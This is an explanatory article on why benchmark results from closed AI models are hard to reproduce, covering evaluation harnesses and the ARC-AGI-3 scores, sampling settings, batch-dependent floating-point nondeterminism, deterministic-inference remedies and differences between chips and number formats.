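# Reproducing results from closed frontier AI models

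## What does it mean to reproduce a result from a closed model?

Reproducing a result means repeating the work behind it and checking whether the result is the same. For AI models, the result is usually a score on a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The strongest models today are closed, meaning that the developer or a partner company hosts them and outsiders can use them only through an API, an interface that lets a program send prompts and receive answers. Anyone checking a developer's score therefore has to repeat the experiment without a copy of the model.

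OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra is a convenient case, because it has two very different scores on one benchmark and neither is a mistake. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and scores higher by using fewer actions. The foundation that runs the benchmark tested the model as well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, the Provider Adapter. (An evaluation harness is the software that poses the tasks, records the answers and scores them.)

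The two harnesses differ in what the model receives from one move to the next. Under the Standard harness, the model has to write visible notes of whatever it will need later. The Provider Adapter also gives the model its earlier private reasoning and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with both settings on. Scores also depended on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum; with the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore meaningful only when reported with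 the harness and effort level.

OpenAI's launch table set the 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was measured before the settings changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the claim on that ground. With ARC Prize's own harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score, since one measures how models compare under the same minimal interface and the other measures how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it.

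### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, the numbers that training has set, turn the text so far into a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then converts those scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here the sum runs over all tokens *j*, and *T* is the temperature. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. If there are only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, the leading token rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%. As the temperature approaches 0, the leading token's probability approaches 100%. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Another setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens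 before the draw. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, it would remove the third token because the other two already cover 91%.

Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so sampling one different token can change the rest of the answer. Setting a seed, the number that fixes the random choices, removes that source of variation. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, removes it too, though small numerical differences between runs can still change which token that is.

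Outside researchers often cannot set sampling parameters such as temperature and top-p. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* states that parameter support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a note that reasoning models generally allow no sampling parameters. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, ignores temperature and top-p for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so a researcher who requests temperature 0 there gets an answer sampled however the provider has chosen.

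### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, even if its training data and code are not public. Fully open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, also come with their training data and code. The provider of a closed model doesn't release the weights, data or code, so outsiders can study the model only as the provider serves it.

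*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) called all the models in its economics-exam experiment through OpenRouter, arguing that it was studying the models as users reach them. No other route existed for models from Anthropic, Google and xAI, or for OpenAI's closed models. The researcher could have run the open-weight models locally, which matters because a gateway's providers may serve the same weights quantized (rounded to fewer bits). *MUIAnno* (2026), a benchmark on understanding mobile app screens, also used APIs throughout, but it included open models partly so that others could later download and retest them.

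The most obvious risk to reproducing a result from a closed model is that the developer will withdraw the model. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, gives the example of Codex, a closed OpenAI model for writing code from August 2021. Nearly a hundred papers had used Codex when OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue it. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model stays usable even if its developer discontinues the model.

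### Four aims that go by one name

People who want to "reproduce" a model's result may want any of four things, and each needs different materials.

In the strictest sense, reproducing a result means getting the same output, token for token. This requires the same weights, input, sampling settings and seed, as well as serving software and chips that do the arithmetic in the same way. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which presents a benchmark of research proposals, notes that closed APIs do not guarantee this. It fixes the seeds in its own code and archives every raw response, so anyone can repeat the analysis from the saved answers. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, also keeps the models' answers but cannot regenerate them bit for bit. Archiving is good practice and lets others find errors in the analysis, but it does not show whether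 the model would answer the same way again.

For most purposes, reproducing a result means getting the same score within error. This requires the same tasks, harness, settings and model version, plus an estimate of how much scores vary by chance. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, compares four public code libraries for GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions. The libraries use different prompt wordings, and their default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature on gpt-oss, an open-weight model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. This is expected, because if each question counts as an independent trial, a score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about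 3 percentage points. An outsider who gets 75% where the developer published 79% therefore has no evidence of a discrepancy.

A reader may care less about the exact score than about whether the conclusion holds in a different set-up. Checking this requires a precisely stated claim and an independent way to test it, but not the original prompts or code. Stable outputs are not enough to show that a conclusion is reproducible. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they answered repeated identical calls, then examined the reproducibility of its own ranking. It identified choices of analysis and specification that could change the headline result even if every model output stayed the same. It concluded that the ranking is what readers remember and what a small sample supports least. In the ARC-AGI-3 case, the claim that Astra far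 outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol holds when the harness changes, but the claim that Astra has saturated the benchmark depends on which harness is used.

Training an equivalent model, meaning one with similar abilities but not necessarily identical weights, is the most demanding aim. It requires the training data, the code, a record of what engineers changed during the run, and the computing power to repeat it. Developers of closed models do not release the data, code or records, and scientific publication does not require it. Under a conference checklist that accompanies *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, researchers presenting a new model should offer either access to it or a way to rebuild it. For closed models, limited access is acceptable if other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". Such access can be enough to check a score or a conclusion,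 but it does not help anyone rebuild the model.

### Reproducibility and replicability

The standard vocabulary distinguishes reproducibility from replicability. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question that each collect their own data. The National Academies expect near bitwise agreement in many cases of reproduction, but for replication they ask only for agreement within the uncertainty inherent in the system.

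Closed models fit this scheme awkwardly because it is unclear what counts as the data. If the data are the model's answers, then sending the prompts to the API again collects new data, and only rerunning the analysis on archived answers is strictly reproduction. A second run does count as an attempt at reproduction if the data are the benchmark questions, but nobody outside the company can confirm that the conditions were the same. Both readings are defensible, so anyone who reports a "reproduced" score should say which meaning they intend.

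Fields also use "reproduce" and "replicate" in opposite senses. *Replicability or reproducibility?*, an article on computational neuroscience, traces one usage to Claerbout, for whom reproducing a result meant running the same software on the same inputs and replicating it meant writing new code from a published description. After an influential paper by Drummond, many authors switched the two. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) gives a history of the confusion. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a scholarly society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its two terms in May 2020. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), "Results Reproduced" now means that a different team got the result with the authors' own materials, and "Results Replicated" means that it used independently developed materials. ACM left the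 older papers unaltered, so a "replicated" badge on a paper from 2019 means what "reproduced" means now.

### The layers behind a score

A published number depends on a series of components besides the training recipe, and a difference in any of them can change the result. The table is from the perspective of an outsider who accesses a closed model through an API and runs the test independently. The system prompt contains the instructions that come before the user's text, and the scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent over many steps.

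| Layer | Can the outsider see it? | Fix it? | Vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and code | No, beyond what the developer describes | No | No |
| Training run | No, beyond what the developer describes | No | No |
| Weights | No | Partly, through a dated snapshot while the provider offers one | Only by choosing another model or version |
| Serving software and chips | No | No | Partly, where several companies host the model |
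| System prompt and settings | Own instructions and requested settings, but not the provider's additions | Partly | Partly; some APIs ignore temperature |
| Reasoning carried between requests | Usually hidden | Partly, where the API has a setting for it | Partly, by switching it on or off |
| Scaffold and test environment | Yes for the outsider's own; the developer's only as published | Yes | Yes |
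| Evaluation harness | Yes for the outsider's own; the developer's only as published | Yes | Yes |
| Grader | Yes if it is code or a person; no if it is another closed model | Yes for code; partly for a closed model | Yes |

Using a snapshot, a dated and fixed version of a model, is the closest an outsider can get to keeping the weights fixed. OpenAI lists GPT-5.5 under both an undated name and an April 2026 snapshot, but it lists GPT-6 Astra only under an undated name. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 is scheduled to shut down on December 11, 2026, which leaves about sixteen months in total to run a study on it and repeat that study.

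Settings can also get lost between the user and the model. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss through OpenRouter, one host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct reasoning effort, and the model performed the same at all three levels. A tester can run an open-weight model locally to check how the levels should affect its performance, but a user of a closed model can't, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that reasoning effort makes no difference.

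Even in the lower rows of the table, which look easier to reproduce, an outsider who controls the harness has to know what the developer did with its own. OpenAI changed different layers for different tests in its launch table. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Astra received an extra message telling it to avoid needless test files and unrelated cleanup. On BenchCAD, the scores for Anthropic's Claude models come from a modified version of the test. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 did the grading, and another Claude model answered the questions that Claude Fable 5.1 refused. OpenAI disclosed all of this in footnotes, which is better than the usual practice described by Marie (2026) in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, where developers often publish scores with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling.

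Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows that a full specification is possible. It documents how Epoch AI runs a 500-task test of software repair, including the prompt, the tools, the token limits and the container, which has no network access. It also explains why 16 tasks are missing and keeps a version history, which readers need to interpret the scores. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits together, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. The old and new results carry the same benchmark name, so the default graph now leaves out the old ones.

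The same record should include the rules for handling failed requests. When Epoch AI compared providers, it retried each failing question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. For its regular published scores, it normally clears such errors before publishing. *Reproducibility Begins Before the First Prompt Is Run*, an essay on evaluation practice, points out that retrying until a valid answer arrives measures an application that retries rather than the model itself.

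The published figure also needs a date. According to The Next Web, Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered metrics. The post gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again, so an outsider who measured 4% would have roughly matched the published rate or found double that rate, depending on when they read the post.

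## Why does the same model answer the same prompt differently?

Even with greedy decoding, which should make output repeatable, the same weights and prompt often give different text on a server that handles many users at once. The chip rounds its sums, so the result depends on the order in which it adds, and that order is affected by the number of other requests on the server.

### Rounding and the order of addition

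Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent, and they round after every addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote with colleagues at that AI company in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to one of them changes nothing. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 0.1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means the result can depend on where the brackets go. Thinking Machines shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up in each order, and got 102 different totals for a sum that should be zero.

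A model's forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into scores for the next token, consists largely of long sums. Matrix multiplication adds up products, and normalisation adds up squares to rescale a list of numbers. Attention, the step in which a token draws on earlier ones, adds up contributions from the whole text. Each operation runs as a kernel, a small program on the chip that can split one long sum among several processors and then combine the partial results.

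*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates how processing rows together can change a sum, using a chip with two processors and a row of four numbers to add. If the row arrives alone, the kernel splits it to keep both processors busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four rows arrive together, each processor takes whole rows and adds from left to right. Suppose the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and the chip keeps three significant digits. The split sum becomes 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. In the left-to-right sum, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000 each time, so the total stays at 1000.

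### Why the order changes from one run to the next

A forward pass normally adds numbers in an order that does not depend on which of the graphics chip's thousands of threads finish first, so thread timing, a common explanation for differing answers, is usually not the cause. Timing can change the order when threads add their results to a shared total as they finish, but Thinking Machines points out that a forward pass normally contains no additions of that kind. Either there are enough rows for each processor to handle complete sums, or the kernel splits the sums in a fixed pattern and combines the parts in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip, every result was identical to the last bit.

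The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to make full use of the chip, changes size from one token to the next as requests arrive and finish. Standard kernels split their sums differently depending on that size. Thinking Machines multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied the same row as part of a batch of 2,048. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products that could each reach a million. The kernel therefore lacked batch invariance, the property that a request's output does not depend on which or how many other requests the server processes with it.

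This is how a forward pass can be deterministic and still give a user unpredictable results. The server returns exactly the same bits when it receives exactly the same set of requests. But a user controls only their own request and cannot see the others, so the load on the server acts as a hidden input. Servers that use other kinds of chip have the same problem.

The batch can affect the arithmetic in several ways. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that serving software uses the batch to choose the number of pieces in an attention sum, the settings for some matrix multiplications, and the method for adding results across chips. How a text is divided between prompt and answer also matters, because a server reads a prompt many tokens at a time (prefill) but generates an answer one token at a time (decode). A prompt of 100 tokens followed by an answer of 50 can therefore produce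 different groupings from a prompt of 150.

### From a rounding error to a different text

These errors are tiny, and most have no visible effect. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured them in the token probabilities of four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran each test question 50 times alongside other questions and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every step until the texts diverged. For about 90% of those tokens, the gap between the highest and lowest probability across runs was under 0.01%, but for roughly 1% it reached 5%.

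The large gaps were at middling probabilities, between about 0.1 and 0.9. The scores themselves fluctuated by similar amounts everywhere, so the pattern comes from the softmax. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

and a small change *d* in the gap between the scores changes *p* by about p(1 − p)d. That is 0.25*d* when the tokens are tied and only about 0.01*d* when the leader has 99%. Greedy decoding picks a different token only if the fluctuation exceeds the gap between the top two scores, which requires a near tie.

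Fu and colleagues also found that the variation grew with batch size but was about the same for all the models, including versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They infer that models differ in repeatability because some more often give two tokens nearly equal probability, or write longer answers, which contain more of these near ties. They partly repeat the thread-timing explanation, but their measurements don't depend on it. They used one chip at a time, whereas the largest models run on many.

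A single changed token can alter the rest of the answer. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, then repeated them on a busy server. For the 80 requests plotted, the two answers typically began with hundreds of identical tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most had almost no further run of matching tokens.

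The best-known demonstration is from Thinking Machines, which requested 1,000 greedy completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long, from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. There were 80 distinct texts, and the most frequent appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 completions, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant kernels and changed nothing else, all 1,000 completions were the same.

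Changes in server load can prevent an output from being reproduced token for token while leaving the benchmark score well within its margin of error. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, at three levels of load. For the open-weight Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. Long agent runs may be affected more, because an early difference can influence more of the later steps.

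Some models are much more repeatable than others under greedy decoding. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared answers to harmful requests across five runs. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B on 17.6%. The grader, Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Haiku, also gave mixed verdicts on 9 of the 154 Qwen prompts whose five answers were identical.

Evidence on closed models is thinner and harder to interpret. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the share of distinct outputs at temperature 0 was about 24% for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the closed models were more consistent in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which counted the different sequences of actions an agent took in five attempts at the same question. At temperature 0, the average was 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro,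 1.4 for GPT-5 and 2.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. This is a looser test than comparing texts, because the wording can change while the actions stay the same. It is also doubtful that GPT-5 ran at temperature 0, because *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The direct remedy is to write kernels that add in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines did this for the three operations that involve long sums:

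- **Normalisation:** One processor always handles a whole row, even if a small batch leaves other processors idle.
- **Matrix multiplication:** The kernel uses one configuration for every batch size, which made it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.
- **Attention:** This is the hardest case, because a long text needs splitting to keep the chip busy. The usual method divides 1,000 tokens into, say, four pieces of 250, with the number of pieces depending on the load. Thinking Machines fixed the size instead, giving three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the boundaries always fall in the same places.

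With all three, a server running the small Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds normally.

Gond and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown on their hardware, where the batch-invariant matrix multiplication was 63% slower than the standard one. They also showed that the slowdown affects every request in the batch. With eleven ordinary requests, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell to 415. They suggest this may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

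LLM-42 makes only selected requests deterministic. It generates tokens with the fast kernels but holds them back from the user. After a few dozen, it recomputes them together in a pass of fixed size, which always adds numbers in the same order. It releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recomputed token, discards the rest and resumes from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with the recomputed ones, since rounding differences left in them could affect later tokens. When one request in eleven was deterministic, the server still generated 911 tokens per second. In the worst workload tested, with every request deterministic, LLM-42 had to discard and regenerate 11% of its tokens.

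Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps most of the standard kernels and controls the batches. It processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy entries so that its size stays constant while the model generates answers. In one test, a step that normally took 19.4 milliseconds took 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels.

The fastest results so far are from Detent, which Xin and colleagues published in November 2026. Many fast kernels already add numbers in a consistent order once their settings are fixed, but the server changes those settings with the batch. Detent finds the few settings that depend on the batch and fixes them in advance, at values tuned for the expected traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another open-source serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3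 times as long. However, one workload took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for a different kind of traffic as it did with settings tuned for its own traffic.

Xin and colleagues also compared Detent with LLM-42, which they had adapted to a newer version of SGLang. On a stream of chat requests, LLM-42's median response time was 15% to 20% longer than Detent's, even when LLM-42 made only 2% of requests deterministic and Detent made all of them deterministic. LLM-42 was slightly faster at processing long documents in bulk when up to 20% of requests were deterministic. These overheads go out of date quickly, since in the same comparison SGLang's own deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast on the newer version as on the one LLM-42's developers had used.

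At least one developer of large models has built such kernels for its own use. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model family, describes two attention kernels. One keeps a whole sequence on a single processor, and the other spreads a sequence over several when the chip would otherwise be partly idle. DeepSeek designed the second to add numbers in the same order as the first. It also replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own and stopped splitting sums in most matrix multiplications. It reports negligible overhead for attention. DeepSeek wanted training and inference to produce identical bits, which helps with debugging and avoids a mismatch that can disrupt reinforcement learning. The kernels do not guarantee that DeepSeek's API will return identical answers.

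New kernels can reintroduce the problem. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 131 released kernels and confirmed that 19 of the 83 that handled batches (23%) broke batch invariance. Because AI agents wrote all of them, the figure is not an estimate for kernels in general. Developers usually judge such kernels on correctness and speed, but a kernel can pass both tests even if its output depends on the batch. When Bao and colleagues added a check for batch invariance to three kernel-writing agents, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept most of their speed.

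### Deterministic modes that are not fully deterministic

Other things besides batch size vary on a server, so batch-invariant kernels may not be enough. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which any two runs with the same model, deployment, prompt and initial sampling state must produce bit-identical scores and the same tokens at every position both runs reach.

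They tested existing software against this definition in two ways on one NVIDIA H200 chip. The first test changed the batch. The second compared the scores from when the model generated a text with the scores from when it read the same text as a prompt. The table gives the number of comparisons in which all scores matched exactly. All the vLLM and SGLang runs used the same attention software, FlashAttention 3.

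| Serving software | Llama 3.1 8B, batch changed | Llama 3.1 8B, generated or read | Gemma 3 4B, batch changed | Gemma 3 4B, generated or read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 | 70 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, standard | 156 of 296 | 59 of 384 | 81 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 206 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
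| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |

Both deterministic modes worked on Llama and failed on Gemma. Some of Gemma's attention layers use only a window of recent tokens, and how the attention software handles that window depends partly on the longest text in the batch. Xin and colleagues found the same two modes batch-invariant on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B. Because the outcome depends on the model, researchers who turn on a deterministic mode should test it with the model they are using.

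Qin and colleagues built an inference engine, Vosti, to meet their definition, with machine-checked proofs that neither its scheduling nor its kernels let other requests affect the scores. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It is slower than the standard software and SGLang's deterministic mode, but it generates tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The proofs assume that the compiler and the chip work correctly. They also don't show that the answers are right, since an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy the definition. Like the other remedies, Vosti guarantees identical results only on the same kind of chip with the same software.

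### What a seed setting guarantees

Users of a closed model can't install any of this and have to rely on the API's settings. The most relevant setting is the seed, which fixes the random numbers used in sampling but not the token probabilities. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.600 and the server chooses it whenever the random number is below that. A seeded random number of 0.5995 selects that token, but if a different batch lowers its probability to 0.599, the same random number selects another one. At temperature 0, the seed makes no difference because no random number is drawn.

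Providers therefore do not guarantee identical answers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to users who keep the seed and every other parameter the same. Responses include a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI changes its server configuration. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says there is a small chance that answers will differ even when the seed, parameters and fingerprint all match. Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models, and its *reproducible output* is less optimistic, describing some variation under those conditions as "not uncommon".

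Among OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Cohere, only Cohere states plainly that repeating a seed will produce the same tokens, though its *predictable outputs* warns that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. The example on that page asks for a single random word, which is a weak test because texts often agree for a hundred tokens before they diverge. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for one of its programming libraries, warns that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature 0.

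Some of these settings are also disappearing. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in its older Chat Completions interface and does not offer it in the newer Responses interface. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error if they set temperature or top-p. Even an accepted setting may not work as expected. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* set temperature to 0.7 for Gemini 3 Pro and got the same sequence of actions in over 99% of runs until it also set top-p below 1.

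If a model does not accept a temperature setting, an outsider cannot request greedy decoding and so cannot separate the effect of rounding from that of random sampling. They can still measure how much the answers vary by repeating the request.

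## How much do results change from one chip to another?

Batch-invariant kernels make answers repeatable on one type of chip, but the same weights can still produce different text on another. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a batch-invariant server with two types of NVIDIA chip from the same generation. The tokens differed in about 58% of the answers on its main tests, but accuracy in each configuration changed by at most one percentage point.

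### Why chips calculate differently

Libraries such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS contain many kernels for the same matrix multiplication and select one based on the chip and the size of the matrices. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a common rule that splits a sum according to the number of processors on the chip. For one multiplication, the rule split the sum into 2 pieces on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100. The paper also tested autotuning, in which software times several versions of a kernel on the local chip and keeps the fastest. Autotuning picked the same version on all three chips for only 3 of 9 multiplications, and repeating it on the A100 changed the choice for one of the nine.

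NVIDIA warns developers that identical inputs may not give bit-identical results on different chip architectures. A user in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0* quotes the cuBLAS documentation, which guarantees bit-identical results only within one software version and on chips with the same architecture and number of processors. Results can be bit-identical across separate machines with the same type of chip, as *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) found with L4 chips rented from two cloud companies.

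Chips may round differently even when they perform operations in the same order. NVIDIA chips do most matrix multiplication on tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers. Tensor cores do not follow IEEE 754, the standard for rounding in floating-point arithmetic, and NVIDIA has not documented most of what they do instead. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out the rules by feeding the chips carefully chosen inputs. They then tested software models against the real tensor cores on random inputs and refined the models until the results matched.

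A tensor core aligns a group of products to a common scale, cuts off the digits that do not fit, and adds the whole group at once. The table shows how many products are in each group and how many binary digits the core keeps after the point, for 16-bit inputs and for the newer 8-bit formats (FP8).

| Chip | Products per group, 16-bit | Digits kept, 16-bit | Products per group, FP8 | Digits kept, FP8 |
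|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | no FP8 | no FP8 |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | no FP8 | no FP8 |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100, H200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

These differences can change a sum. Suppose a tensor core has sixteen products to add. The first is 1, the second and ninth are 2⁻²⁴, and the rest are zero. The core returns a 32-bit number, and the next such number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. The A100 adds the first eight products, gets 1 + 2⁻²⁴ and rounds it down to 1. It then adds the other eight and rounds the total down to 1 again. The H100 adds all sixteen at once and gets 1 + 2⁻²³, which it can return exactly.

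In FP8, results can also depend on which instruction the kernel uses. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that two of NVIDIA's matrix instructions give bit-for-bit identical results on 16-bit inputs but not on FP8 inputs.

Even when a chip's rounding is undocumented, it is deterministic, so software can reproduce it. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that imitates tensor cores on an ordinary processor and matched the chips exactly on 100,000 random multiplications. An auditor could use it to check a company's calculations, but would need the model's weights and the type of chip the company used. The software does not yet cover attention.

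### Number formats

The size of these rounding differences depends on how many digits the number format keeps. Each format uses one bit for the sign and divides the rest between the exponent, which sets the range, and the fraction, which sets the precision.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
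| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |

BF16, a common format for running language models, has the same range as FP32 in half the space but much less precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, a gap of 0.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so BF16 rounds the total up to 1.0078. If 1 is added before 0.0027, each small number is less than half the gap and is rounded away, leaving 1. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

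### Twelve ways to run one model

Yuan and colleagues measured how much benchmark scores change with the hardware and batch size. They used greedy decoding to run four open-weight models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They tested each model in all twelve combinations of chip type (A100 or L40S), number of chips (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests).

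The largest effect was on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answer to a given question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. These figures are often quoted as a variation of "up to 9%" and "9,000 tokens", but they are standard deviations, and the full range from the lowest to the highest score is wider. The standard deviation of accuracy fell to 5.74 points in FP16 and to zero in FP32. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, had a standard deviation of only 1.71 points in BF16.

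In one example, one set-up gave the next token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another set-up gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, and the two answers diverged from that token on. On AIME'24, the reasoning model's answers first diverged after an average of 46 tokens in BF16 and 430 in FP16.

The 9-point figure doesn't isolate the effect of the chip, because the number of chips and the batch size also changed. On A100s alone, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems in BF16, or 36.7% to 53.3%. Yuan and colleagues also found that token probabilities varied slightly more on A100s than on L40Ss, and suggested that differences in floating-point hardware were a likely reason. But Khattak and Mikaitis found that the two chips' tensor cores behave identically on 16-bit inputs, so the choice of kernel is a more plausible explanation.

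Cooper and colleagues isolated the effect of the chip more cleanly. They ran three open-weight models on a single A100, L40S or H100, always with greedy decoding, the same software and a batch size of 32. In BF16, across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of questions got different text on at least one pair of chips. When they repeated a run on the same chip with another seed, 0% to 25% of the comparisons differed. The two measures are not quite the same, because the first counts a question if any pair of chips produces different text, but the gap is large enough to show that the chip itself has an effect.

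### LayerCast and ReproFuse

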